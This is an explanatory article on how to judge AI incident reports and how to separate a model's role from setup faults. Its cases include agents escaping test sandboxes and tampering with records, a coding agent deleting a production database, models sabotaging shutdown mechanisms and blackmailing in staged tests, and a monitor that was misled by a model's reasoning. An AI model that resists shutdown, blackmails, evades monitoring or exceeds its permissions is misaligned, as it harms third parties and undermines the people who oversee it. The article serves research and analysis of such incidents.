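# Judging AI incident reports: model misbehaviour, human error, faulty test setups and selective reporting

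## What is an AI incident report, and what can be wrong with one?

An AI incident report is an account of an event in which an AI system caused or helped to cause harm, or took an action that nobody had authorised. Developers write such reports about their own models, companies write them about the products they run, and journalists write them from interviews and leaked documents. The AI Incident Database, a nonprofit project, gathers many of these reports in a public collection. So does a monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries.

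In July 2026 two leading developers published reports about their own systems within nine days of each other. OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a closed test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) followed, describing Claude models that had entered the computer systems of three organisations during security tests. How worrying the AI is in either case depends on whether the cause lay in the model, in the software and permissions around it, in the people who ran it, or in the way someone selected and told the story.

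### The model and what surrounds it

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as a computer program that processes inputs to perform tasks such as prediction or generation. A language model on its own produces only text. To delete a file or send an email, it needs other software, called a harness (sometimes a "scaffold"), that gives it a task, reads the text it produces and carries out the actions written there. An agent is a model that works through a task in this way, using tools over many steps.

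The harness is part of the setup, which is everything around the model: the instructions, tools, permissions, network access, monitoring and the task itself. The same model can behave quite differently in two setups. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* explains that anyone who tests "an agent" is testing the harness and the model together. It gives an example from Terminal-Bench, a collection of technical tasks. If a task asks for a script without specifying where to save it, and the automatic checker looks in one particular place, an agent can write a good script and still fail. The guide adds that when a leading model fails a task on every one of many attempts, the task is usually broken. The guide is about test scores, but a report of misconduct depends on the setup in the same way.

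Testers usually run risky tasks in a sandbox, a computing environment that is supposed to have no connection to other systems. If an engineer misconfigures the sandbox by leaving internet access open, the model can reach real machines even though its instructions describe a simulation.

The main evidence about any run is the transcript, which records the instructions, the model's written reasoning, its actions and their results. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the run ends. For example, an agent may write that it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation. The written reasoning, called the chain of thought, may not reflect what drives the model's actions. In September 2026 Anthropic revised its account of its test incidents, partly because it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their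 own beliefs.

Misalignment is behaviour that departs from what the developer or user intended because of the model's own dispositions. Unintended behaviour caused by a wrong setting is therefore not misalignment. Definitions differ slightly. Bengio and colleagues define misalignment as a propensity to use capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, call a system misaligned if it pursues unintended objectives. A model that pursues exactly the task its user set, but recklessly, fits the first, broader definition more easily than the second, and some disputes over whether an incident "was misalignment" result from this difference.

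### Incidents, near misses, staged tests and hypotheticals

Headlines tend to run together events that happened, events that almost happened, experiments, and stories.

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's behaviour caused or contributed to real harm or unauthorised action. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) lists the harms that the OECD counts: injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and harm to property (including financial loss), communities or the environment. The harm may be indirect, and may come from a system's development or use as well as from a malfunction.

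A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, as when an agent issues a command to delete a company's records and a permission check blocks it. Perset and Aranda classify near misses as "hazards" rather than incidents. The AI Incident Database indexes both "harms or near harms", so an entry there does not necessarily mean that anyone was harmed. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) treats the question as a design choice. One of the seven dimensions in its framework is how far a risk must have materialised before a report is due.

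A finding from a staged test concerns a situation that researchers built. The best-known example is Anthropic's study of "agentic misalignment" from June 2025, which *I must delete the evidence* (2026) summarises. The researchers gave models the emails of a fictional company, from which a model could learn that another agent with different goals was about to replace it, or that the company was changing direction. In many cases the model acted against the company, sometimes by simulated blackmail. In one scenario, which the researchers called "highly improbable", the model often failed to report an emergency that threatened the life of a fictional executive. Researchers can repeat and vary such a test, which they can seldom do with a real event, but it is uncertain how well the results apply to ordinary use. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 studies of properties such as strategic deception and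 self-preservation, and found none whose results they could confidently extend to real deployment. They rate the evidence for loss of control as "weakly plausible", which is a grade for the quality and direction of the studies, not an estimate of probability. The studies cover models released up to mid-2025.

A hypothetical scenario describes something that has not happened, even in an experiment. In 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a conference in Britain about a drone that had "killed" its operator in what sounded like a simulation. The story spread widely. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* reports that the Royal Aeronautical Society, which had hosted the event, then added a notice saying Hamilton "mis-spoke" and had been describing a thought experiment. Hamilton said the Air Force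 had never run the experiment.

An event can also change category partway through. Anthropic's 2026 security exercises began as staged tests and became incidents when the models reached real companies.

### From the event to the headline

A report passes through several hands, and a different error can enter with each.

An AI incident report begins with a run in which something goes wrong. The operators may be mistaken about the conditions of that run. If they think the network is closed when it is open, everyone who relies on their description will be mistaken too. For example, neither Anthropic nor the partner that built its tests knew that the machines had internet access.

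Then somebody has to notice the event. Few people read transcripts in bulk, and victims may see nothing unusual. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the time of its report had not detected the intrusions. Investigators can miss events too. Anthropic later disclosed that its first search, which covered about 141,000 runs, had overlooked a set of transcripts containing a fourth case. Events missed at this stage do not appear in any count of reports.

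Next the company classifies what it has found, for example as an attack, a software fault, a user's error or misalignment. It may name the wrong cause, or only one of two causes, and it has an interest in which cause it names. In December 2025 an Amazon service that helps customers track their cloud spending failed in one region. The Financial Times reported a 13-hour interruption involving Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent. According to The Decoder's account of that report, Kiro had decided to delete and recreate a customer-facing system. Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The two accounts largely agree that an AI tool was involved and that the access controls were wrong, but they differ over which of these to call the cause.

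Someone then decides whether the public hears of it. Amazon wrote an internal report on the interruption but never released it, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, and the newspaper relied on four unnamed people. The risk at this stage is selective reporting, where some events are published and others aren't, for reasons unrelated to how often they happen or how bad they are. Leaks don't fix this, because the people who leak also choose what to disclose. A developer that has reported no incidents may still have had some.

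The last kinds of incident report come from the press and from incident databases. In April 2026 the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for rental businesses. The trade publication Computing ran the story as *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* (Computing). Further down, the article reported that PocketOS's founder, Crane, blamed the cloud provider, Railway, more than the agent. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* listed Crane's complaints that a single call to Railway's interface could wipe a storage volume without any confirmation, that the backups sat on the same volume as the live data, and that the access tokens carried broad permissions. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*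 (2026), a monitor entry with an AI-generated summary, attributes the harm to the agent's "autonomous decision".

Crane is a harmed customer, so his ranking of the culprits is not neutral either. Much of the story's appeal came from a passage that the agent generated after the deletion, which Computing quoted: "I guessed instead of verifying." Like a chain of thought, this apparent confession is text that a model generated about itself, so an investigator has to check it against the logs.

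### Six ways in which AI leads to harm

Anyone classifying an incident needs a list of possible causes that includes more than the AI's own behaviour. In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, Hoffmann (2025), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), identifies six mechanisms of harm, based on more than 200 cases in the AI Incident Database. The first three involve intentional harm, and the other three unintentional harm.

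| Mechanism | How the harm arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | A developer builds the system for a harmful purpose | Apps that create sexual images of people without their consent |
| AI misuse | A user turns the system to harm, against the developer's intentions | State-sponsored hackers using ChatGPT for phishing |
| Attacks on AI systems | An attacker compromises the system or gets round its safeguards | Prompts that lead a chatbot to break its own rules |
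| AI failures | The system makes an error, malfunctions, degrades or gives biased output | An Arkansas algorithm that miscalculated care hours for disabled people |
| Failures of human oversight | The people supervising the system fail to catch or overrule its errors | Reviewers who upheld false accusations of cheating |
| Integration harm | A system works as intended but does damage in the place where someone has put it | Starbucks scheduling software that gave staff erratic hours |

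The cheating case shows how two mechanisms can combine, because the software was faulty and the human check failed to catch its faults. A testing company used voice recognition to find people who had sat English exams on behalf of visa applicants. Over three years the software flagged 97% of recordings as suspicious, which should have caused alarm. The company invalidated a result only if two employees agreed, but they still invalidated more than half of the flagged tests. The UK government cancelled visas based on those decisions.

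Hoffmann then applied the list to a random sample of 200 incidents. AI failure was the most common mechanism, recorded in 89 incidents but not in the other 111. The database they came from depends on journalism and over-represents attention-grabbing cases, so these figures are not shares of all AI harm. In 48 of the incidents, Hoffmann could not tell whether a developer had built the system to do harm or a user had misused it.

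"AI failure" is also a much wider category than misalignment. It includes biased scores for criminal defendants and faulty facial recognition matches, which a model's dispositions would do little to explain. No mechanism on the list neatly matches a wrong permission or an open network port. If an agent did damage using access rights it should not have had, the incident would probably count as an AI failure, a failure of oversight, or both.

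### Blaming the model and excusing it

With agents of this kind, people can easily make the mistake of blaming the model for a faulty setup, or the opposite mistake of excusing the model because the setup was faulty. An invented example shows why.

A company asks an agent to clear out a test copy of its customer database. An engineer has mistakenly given the agent's account the right to delete the live database as well. The agent cannot open the test copy. It finds the live database, which has a similar name, assumes it is the test copy, and deletes it without asking, destroying the customer records.

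"Rogue AI destroys customer data" is accurate about who issued the command but omits the engineer's mistake. With the right permissions, the same command would have produced an error message, and the event would have been a near miss. "Permission error leads to data loss" omits the agent's guess about which database the company meant. A more careful agent with the same permission would have stopped to ask. Correcting either fault would have saved the records, so both were causes, and evidence for one is not evidence against the other. The company also needs to fix both, because an agent that guesses will sooner or later be given another permission that is too broad, and a replacement agent would inherit the same access if the permission were left unchanged.

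How much the episode reveals about the model depends on details that headlines rarely include. If the instructions had stated that every database within reach was a disposable copy, a careful agent might well have done the same, and the setup would explain most of what happened. If instead the database had "production" in its name, and the agent noted this in its written reasoning before the deletion, the permission would be just as wrong, but the case against the model would be much stronger.

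The same test applies to Amazon's argument that its misconfigured role could have caused trouble with any developer tool, or with manual action. The argument is a good reason to think the role was dangerous, but it doesn't show whether an engineer with the same access and the same problem to fix would have entered the same command.

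## How can an investigator separate the model's part from the setup's part?

To learn whether an engineer would have entered the same command, Amazon would have to put one in the agent's position and see what happened. Any claim that the model or the setup caused an incident depends on what would have happened with a different model or setup, which the logs don't record.

### Two causes of one event

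One way to set out the problem is to write the chance of harm as P(harm | model, setup), meaning the probability of harm given a particular model in a particular setup. Take the invented agent that deleted a live database because an engineer had given its account too broad a permission. Suppose investigators could run the same job hundreds of times, with this model or a safer one, and with the permission as it was or repaired. They might get these results, which are also invented:

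| | Faulty setup | Repaired setup |
|---|---|---|
| This model | 80% | 0% |
| A safer model | 10% | 0% |

A but-for cause is something without which the event would not have happened. The faulty permission was one, because repairing it lowers the chance of harm from 80% to 0%. Swapping in the safer model lowers it from 80% to 10%, so of the roughly 80 harmful runs in every 100, at least 70 would have ended well with that model. The model was therefore very probably a but-for cause too.

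A statement such as "70% of the harm was due to the model" has no fixed meaning unless the speaker also gives the rule for dividing the harm and the alternatives compared. Here, repairing the setup removes 80 percentage points of risk and swapping in the safer model removes 70, which adds up to 150 points when the total risk is only 80. An investigator can make the shares add up by starting from the safer model in the repaired setup and changing one thing at a time, but the answer then depends on the order. If the fault comes first, the risk rises from 0% to 10%, and the worse model then raises it to 80%, so the model accounts for 70 of the 80 points, or 87.5%. If the worse model comes first, the risk stays at 0% until the fault adds all 80 points, so the model accounts for none of them. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result, averages the two orders and gives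 the model about 44%.

Assigning percentage shares to the model and the setup would make sense if their effects added up, for instance if this model raised the risk by 20 points in either setup. That rarely happens when the setup contains a barrier, because a working barrier brings the risk to zero whatever the model is like. Anthropic believes its four test incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. That may well be right, but it only covers the repaired setup and doesn't show how high the risk would have been with a safer model in the faulty one.

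What an incident reveals about the model depends largely on how often a safer model would have done the same thing in the same setup. If the safer model had deleted the database in 75% of runs, almost any model would have done it, and the company would learn little about this one. The investigator also needs to specify the comparison, which could be the previous version, a competitor's model or a careful engineer. Someone who writes that a configuration error caused an incident has already chosen a comparison, usually without saying so.

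In practice, investigators start with one run or a handful, all with this model in the faulty setup. They use the methods below to try to estimate the rest of the table or to find out why the model acted as it did. Anthropic used nearly all of these methods in its September 2026 reassessment and described the weaknesses of each.

### Reading the reasoning and asking questions

Anthropic's main method is to read what the model did alongside the reasons it gave in its chain of thought. This works best for showing what the model had noticed, such as the word "production" in a database's name. It is harder to interpret what the chain of thought leaves out, because models do not write down everything that influences them. A stated reason may also be a justification for a step the model was going to take anyway.

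A model's reasoning is sometimes hard to read. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the testing organisation Apollo Research, told US senators in September 2026 that researchers had seen an OpenAI model reason partly in something other than English that people could not fully follow (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Investigators also need an intact record, and agents in the Hugging Face breach tried to interfere with the record. Outsiders usually have no such record. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), existing incident reporting relies largely on public data, which leaves out the chain of thought and the agent's browsing history.

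An investigator can also question the model by cutting the transcript off at some point, inserting a message from a human as if someone had interrupted the run, and collecting many answers. For the database agent, it would be good to stop just before the deletion and ask which database it was about to delete. Repeating the question at many points in the transcript shows when the answer changes.

The wording of a question affects the answer, however. Anthropic found that "What's going on?" often drew a different response from "Are you connected to the real internet?" One of its models said in 75% of answers that it was authorised to attack a company's system, but conceded every time that it wasn't when asked who had authorised it. A pointed question can make a model consider something it didn't consider during the original run. A sensible answer therefore shows only that the model could have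 recognised the problem at the time.

A related check separates inability from bias. The investigator shows a fresh copy of the model the evidence from the run, one piece at a time, and asks what each piece indicates. If the fresh copy correctly reads what the original misread, the model had the ability, and something during the run skewed its judgement. The check has a similar weakness, because it directs the fresh copy's attention to a question the original may not have been considering.

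### Restarting the run with something changed

An investigator can avoid relying on self-reports by resampling, which means restarting the model from a chosen point in the transcript, usually after an edit, and counting how often it takes the same action. If the database agent acted because it mistook the live database for a test copy, then adding "production" to the database's name should make it stop more often. The investigator has to check whether the model noticed the new name and whether it then behaved differently. If it noticed but took the same action just as often, the action probably didn't depend on the mistaken belief.

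An investigator can also edit the setup and replay the run. In one incident, the model's assigned target had gone offline, so the task was impossible. Anthropic replayed the run with an added instruction that let the model end a broken task without penalty. The model ended the task in every replay that started when it found the target missing, but in only 40% of those that started later, when it was debating whether its surroundings were real. The lack of a permitted way to stop was evidently part of the cause.

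Replays only imitate the original run, though. In the longer ones, another Claude model makes up the result of each command, and the edits never fit the original environment perfectly. The restarted model also starts with everything the first run had already done, and tends to continue in the same direction. Claude Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when Anthropic inserted a reminder of the task's limits immediately before the next step, and in 40% when the reminder was three steps back.

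Replays that start just before a harmful act do not measure how often a run reaches that point, either. If 80% of replays end in harm but only one run in a thousand gets that far, the overall chance of harm is 0.08%. Results from short replays are also hard to extrapolate to long runs. An internal research model at Anthropic broke off its attack in 5.5% of replays lasting up to ten actions. If each ten actions carried an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would stop within 100 actions about 43% of the time. If its decisions were strongly correlated, it might never stop. Anthropic does not know which case is closer to the truth.

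### Putting other models in the same place

To estimate how a safer model would have behaved, investigators run other models under the same conditions. Anthropic had nine Claude models continue from critical moments in three of its incident transcripts. In one, Mythos 5 had settled on a plan to upload malicious code to a public software repository. Mythos 5 held back from the next step in about 23% of replays, while Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 held back every time. The situation alone therefore can't explain what Mythos 5 did.

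The ranking did not hold in another transcript. At the point where the internal research model was about to target neighbouring machines, Opus 5 almost never held back, whereas Mythos 5 held back in about 38% of replays. A single comparison, made in whichever setup happened to go wrong, can make a model look better or worse than it is. These replays also cover only one step, and they start each model from a history that a different model produced. Opus 5 might never have reached that point on its own.

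For that reason Anthropic also rebuilt the scenario and had each model start from the beginning. The task was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model must get a hidden piece of data from a target system, and the only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Anthropic counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as planting a backdoored software package or breaking into a third party's system. Mythos 5 did so in 82% of runs, Opus 5 in 31%, the newer Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33% and Sonnet 5 in 12%. Rebuilding is the best way to fill in the whole two-by-two table, because investigators control both the model and the setup from the start.

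Unlike in the real incident, the internet in the reconstruction is fake, so a model that concludes it is in a simulation is correct. The automated auditor that runs the scenario also tries to provoke bad behaviour, which probably inflates the rates. Nobody knows how often comparable conditions arise in ordinary use, and Anthropic has reservations even about the exact order of the models. These features of the setup are less likely to explain the gap between 82% and 12% than the one between 31% and 33%.

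### Looking inside the model and at its training

Interpretability tools examine a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while producing text. Anthropic used a natural language autoencoder, which describes activations in a paragraph of text, and a "template lens", which scores how closely an activation resembles those that usually precede a given word. If a model writes that a website is simulated but both tools find signs of a real one in its activations, investigators have some reason to doubt the written account.

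However, the autoencoder can make things up, and the lens only scores single words. Even an accurate description may be ambiguous. One description read "building a justification for continuing", but the model was writing an argument for continuing at that moment, so the tool may have been describing the text rather than detecting bad faith. In work on a different model, Anthropic found no reliable trace of the same kind of signal in answers where the model had agreed to stop. That control makes the signal more credible, though it appeared in only 10 of the 210 answers in question.

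Anthropic says it trusts the model's chain of thought and its answers to follow-up questions most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. Researchers do have that experience, but both methods also depend on the model knowing why it acted and reporting it honestly, and Anthropic had to correct its mistake of trusting such reports too much. When a well-designed replay contradicts what the model wrote, the replay probably deserves more weight.

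These methods don't show where a disposition came from. A developer can test a suspected cause in training by taking a copy of the model saved partway through, removing the suspect material or adding something to counter it, and continuing training from there. Anthropic tried adding countering material with Mythos 5, and scored how far the model bent its reasoning towards a convenient conclusion, from 1 (best) to 10. The saved copy averaged about 5.2 and the released model about 4.1. A version trained on more tasks designed to teach appropriate limits averaged about 2.8.

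Anthropic has also run the reverse experiment by training a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 to reward hack, meaning to score well in ways a task's designers did not intend. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face breach, this variant carried out the attack in 38% of runs. None of the eight production models Anthropic tested did so in any run.

Neither result shows what went wrong in a particular case. A countermeasure can reduce a behaviour whatever its cause, and training that can produce a behaviour may not have caused it this time. Anthropic looked for a single root cause of the skewed reasoning in Mythos 5 and did not find one. Retraining is also expensive, and outsiders cannot do it without the developer's help.

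### When language models do the grading

Most of the percentages above are based on language models' classifications of the replays. Anthropic used models because there were thousands of replays, too many for people to read. It checked the outputs the models flagged, but not every output.

Suppose such a grader catches 80% of harmful runs and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. Applied to the invented table, it would report 65% where the true rate is 80%, 12.5% where it is 10%, and 5% where it is zero. The order of the conditions and the large gap between them would remain, but an investigator who saw 5% instead of zero might conclude that the repaired setup was still unsafe. Anthropic therefore has more confidence in comparisons between conditions than in absolute rates.

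Comparisons are reliable only if the grader makes the same errors in both conditions. Its errors may differ if the text that changes between conditions also influences the grader. Anthropic saw a version of this in a monitoring system that uses a language model to look for sabotage and recklessness. The monitor flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the real incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. An investigator who relies on graders should run them with and without the chain of thought, and have people read a random sample of the runs the grader passed as well as those it flagged.

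### Independent investigations and the access they need

So far, mostly developers have used these methods, on their own models. In July 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests the capabilities and risks of AI systems, published a proposal for outside investigations. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and examine the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading this work or at least reviewing it closely.

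METR divides the questions into two groups. The first concerns the scope and character of the behaviour: which models took part, under what conditions and with which safeguards active, how their reasoning developed, whether they deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have gone further in other circumstances. The second concerns root causes: whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned fixes would address its origin. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and suggests a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner.

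METR asks for the access its methods require. Investigators need to be able to run every model involved in order to resample. They also need complete transcripts, or environments in which to reconstruct what happened. They should be able to run classifiers over the training data to see how often similar behaviour occurred there. For the most thorough investigations, METR recommends ablations, in which the developer removes part of the training data to see what changes. METR also asks for interviews with staff, which may matter most for identifying the setup's part in an incident, since a transcript does not record who opened a network connection or why.

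Outside investigators have had less than this. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined the Hugging Face breach with help from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. The three investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises and concentrated on a single week in July, according to the scope statement reproduced by the research blog beSpacific (2026). The scope excluded earlier incidents during training and OpenAI's own investigation. An inquiry with those limits can describe what the agents did but can hardly trace the behaviour to its origin.

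METR's later agreement with Anthropic is broader. It runs for eight weeks and can be extended, covers transcripts from outside the incident period, and allows employees to share confidential information. Anthropic's summary of the terms does not mention retraining.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) goes further and calls for evaluators who work inside a company with the same access as its employees. It argues that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model, and that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it is trying to become such an evaluator. The argument still fits the two-by-two table, half of which is about the setup.

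### The objection that safety is not a property of models

Some critics think that trying to isolate a model's part is misconceived. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property* (March 2024) that, with a few exceptions, nobody can ask whether a model is safe without specifying the context in which people use it.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is phishing, the use of fraudulent emails to steal passwords or install malicious software. A phishing email may be an ordinary message about an urgent deadline, with a link. The malicious part is the page behind the link, which the model never sees. A model that could not write phishing emails would have to refuse to write emails at all. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model, for example in email scanners. They add that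 the belief that a model itself can be made safe persists because it is convenient, especially since it would give simple answers about who is accountable.

McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, note that safety engineers have traditionally assessed a system in its context of use, such as a self-driving car on a given type of road at a given speed. But work on the most advanced AI models typically looks at properties that aren't tied to a specific application, such as the ability to evade human control.

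Narayanan and Kapoor are right that P(harm | model) is undefined until someone specifies a setup, but models can still differ within the same setup. In Anthropic's rebuilt exercise, where only the model changed, the rate of severe harm ranged from 12% to 82%. *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), a direct reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, argues that some safety measures work best on the model and others on the system around it, so a blanket rule against either is unhelpful.

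The essay is mainly about misuse. It says that its argument applies "less strongly" to accidents and reward hacking, and it does not call alignment work useless. The argument depends on the model lacking the information it would need to behave well, which investigators can often check in an incident with an agent. For the database agent, the argument is much weaker if the live database was clearly labelled, but applies almost unchanged if the instructions were misleading. The shifting rankings in Anthropic's replays also support a moderate form of the objection, since a model that is safer in one setup may not be safer in another.

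### Cause, fault and legal liability

Even a complete two-by-two table would identify only causes, meaning what would have changed the outcome, and would not settle who is to blame. Fault depends on whether someone took less care than others could reasonably expect, and liability is legal responsibility for the harm.

Someone can cause an incident without being at fault, or be at fault without having caused it. An engineer may cause a data loss through a setting that no reasonable colleague would have questioned. A company may be at fault for running no monitoring, even if monitoring would have missed the event. People can also be at fault for what a model does, because they decide how to train it. For example, Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5 and released the one trained without certain tasks meant to teach appropriate limits, partly because its employees found that version more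 usable. It is now reasonably confident that leaving those tasks out was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's misalignment.

The legal questions are largely unsettled. According to Liu, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, testified at the September hearing that state negligence and product-liability law may apply to AI companies, as may laws against unfair or deceptive practices. Criminal statutes fit less well because they traditionally require proof of human intent. Ohm urged Congress to consider strict liability when agents cause injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure, so that a company would have to pay even if no one proved it was careless.

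The day before the hearing, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law over the Hugging Face breach. The group wants a court order barring the company and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission, and is not asking for damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit" but acknowledges that the breach was serious.

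In court, the importance of separating the model's part from the setup's part depends on the liability rule and on who supplied what. Under negligence, a claimant would have to show where care was lacking, in the training or the containment. Under strict liability, a developer that both trained the model and ran the setup would owe the same damages whichever was at fault. The division would matter more in a case like the PocketOS deletion, where the model, the coding tool and the cloud service came from three different companies, each with a reason to blame the others.

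## What does misbehaviour in a staged test show about a model?

In a staged test, researchers write the whole setup, including the temptation to misbehave, and may revise it many times before a model does something alarming. A headline about an AI that blackmailed an engineer can therefore be accurate without showing how much the scenario contributed to the model's behaviour.

What a test can show also depends on whether the claim is about capability or propensity. A capability is something a model can do, for instance when a user tells it to, and a propensity is how likely the model is to do it under stated conditions. One clear run can be enough to show a capability, but a claim about propensity needs many runs and something to compare them with. Researchers still argue over how to interpret the two best-known tests of 2025, on shutdown and blackmail, although the models tested are now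 old.

### The shutdown-resistance dispute

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models simple maths problems to solve on a computer. Partway through, the model received a notice that the computer would shut down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of the first 100 runs, so that it could finish the problems. Palisade then told the models to "allow yourself to be shut down". According to *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, its July 2025 post, three OpenAI models still sabotaged the mechanism in some runs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro always complied with that instruction, and Grok 3 and two Claude 4 models never resisted, with or without it.

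In *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, proposed a simpler explanation than a drive to survive. They pointed out that the models had been given conflicting instructions, since a model that allowed the shutdown could not finish the maths. They built a similar environment in which the model ran a command to fetch each new problem, and the third problem came with a warning that the next fetch would shut the machine down. They counted a model as compliant only if it ran the command immediately, so trying to submit the answers early, for example, counted as a failure. This was stricter than Palisade's measure, which counted only successful sabotage.

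Gemini 2.5 Pro did the following over 1,000 runs in each condition:

| Condition | Complied immediately |
|---|---|
| Solve the problems, with no advance mention of a shutdown | 7% |
| Told in advance to comply with any shutdown notice | 84% |
| Told that complying takes precedence, and how to comply | 100% |
| As above, and told that a newer model will replace it after a wipe | 100% |
| Original instructions, but the shutdown request comes after the maths is finished | 100% |

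OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three conditions, over 500 runs each. The condition in the last row is the most informative because it removes the conflict without adding a stronger order to obey. The result in the third row is harder to interpret because two things changed at once. Rajamanoharan and Nanda had noticed that Gemini sometimes stopped issuing commands because it thought this was how to accept a shutdown, so they also explained what to do. Some of the earlier "non-compliance" was evidently confusion about the procedure.

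Others had raised the same objection with Palisade, and it tried four clearer prompts of its own. The strongest told the model that allowing the shutdown should take priority over "literally any other instruction". Resistance fell, but some OpenAI models still resisted often. One of them, codex-mini, prevented the shutdown in 47% of runs despite instructions to allow it even if the task was unfinished. Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried Palisade's prompts in their own environment and confirmed that these worked less well than their own prompts. Small changes in wording had large effects, so both sets of results can be right.

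Palisade also tested the survival explanation directly by warning the models that the computer held their only copy and that they would "never run again". Resistance rose substantially in every model it tested, though Palisade thought the models probably recognised the warning as fiction. A reader reran the experiment with a prompt that gave the model points for letting the shutdown happen, and found that the warning then made no appreciable difference. One of Palisade's own researchers wrote in the discussion that a survival drive was mostly not a good explanation of the results, so the two sides disagreed less on this point than it might seem.

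A later Palisade study tested thirteen models. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, reports that o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. Telling the models to comply reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the instruction gave shutdown priority over everything else. Thorstad notes that the study used a single task in which resisting did no significant harm, and that one model accounted for most of the resistance that remained after an instruction to comply.

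Removing the conflict between instructions brought the rate of resistance to zero in Rajamanoharan and Nanda's environment, so the conflict was necessary for the resistance there. But the models in Palisade's first tests all faced the same conflict, and o3 usually sabotaged the shutdown mechanism while Claude Opus 4 never did. Grok 4 and GPT-5 also resisted at different rates under the same instruction. Something about the models therefore mattered too, but it may be only how strongly each one favours finishing a task, not a wish to survive. Ambiguity also does not explain well why the models Palisade tested resisted more often when it moved its instruction to the system prompt, which holds the standing orders that OpenAI trains its models to put above a user's requests.

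Rajamanoharan and Nanda classify the behaviour as a risk of accidents from unclear instructions and don't regard it as good evidence that the model has its own agenda. A critic commenting on their post replied that people had always feared exactly this reasoning, that almost any goal is easier to achieve if nobody switches the system off, and doubted that developers could keep adding an instruction against every harmful shortcut. One of the two researchers answered that a goal from the prompt is much less dangerous than one the model carries from task to task, because a developer can limit it in the same prompt. The experiment can't settle this disagreement because it only involved a goal from the prompt.

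### What the blackmail scenarios forced

The blackmail tests began with Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which covers pre-release tests. Anthropic told Opus 4 to act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it emails implying that an engineer was about to replace it with another AI system and was having an affair. The system prompt told it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair in 84% of runs, even when the emails said that its replacement shared its values and was more capable.

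Anthropic designed the scenario so that the model could only blackmail the engineer or accept replacement. When Opus 4 had other options, it strongly preferred ethical methods, such as emailing pleas to the people in charge. The 84% is therefore the rate of blackmail when the model has no milder way to save itself and the prompt has encouraged it to think strategically. Anthropic described such extreme actions as rare and difficult to elicit in the final model, though more common than in earlier ones.

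Anthropic's study of agentic misalignment in June 2025 extended such tests to 16 models from several developers. Fortune (2025) highlighted a few of them, with blackmail rates of 96% for Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 80% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta. Particle.news' *Anthropic’s Study Finds Most Leading AI Models Will Resort to Blackmail* lists much lower rates from adapted versions of the scenario: 12% for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, 9% for o3 and 1% for o4-mini. The adaptations make a strict ranking impossible. Still, o3 seldom turned to blackmail even though it sabotaged its shutdown more often than any other model in Palisade's first tests, which is hard to reconcile with a single drive for self-preservation that shows up in every test.

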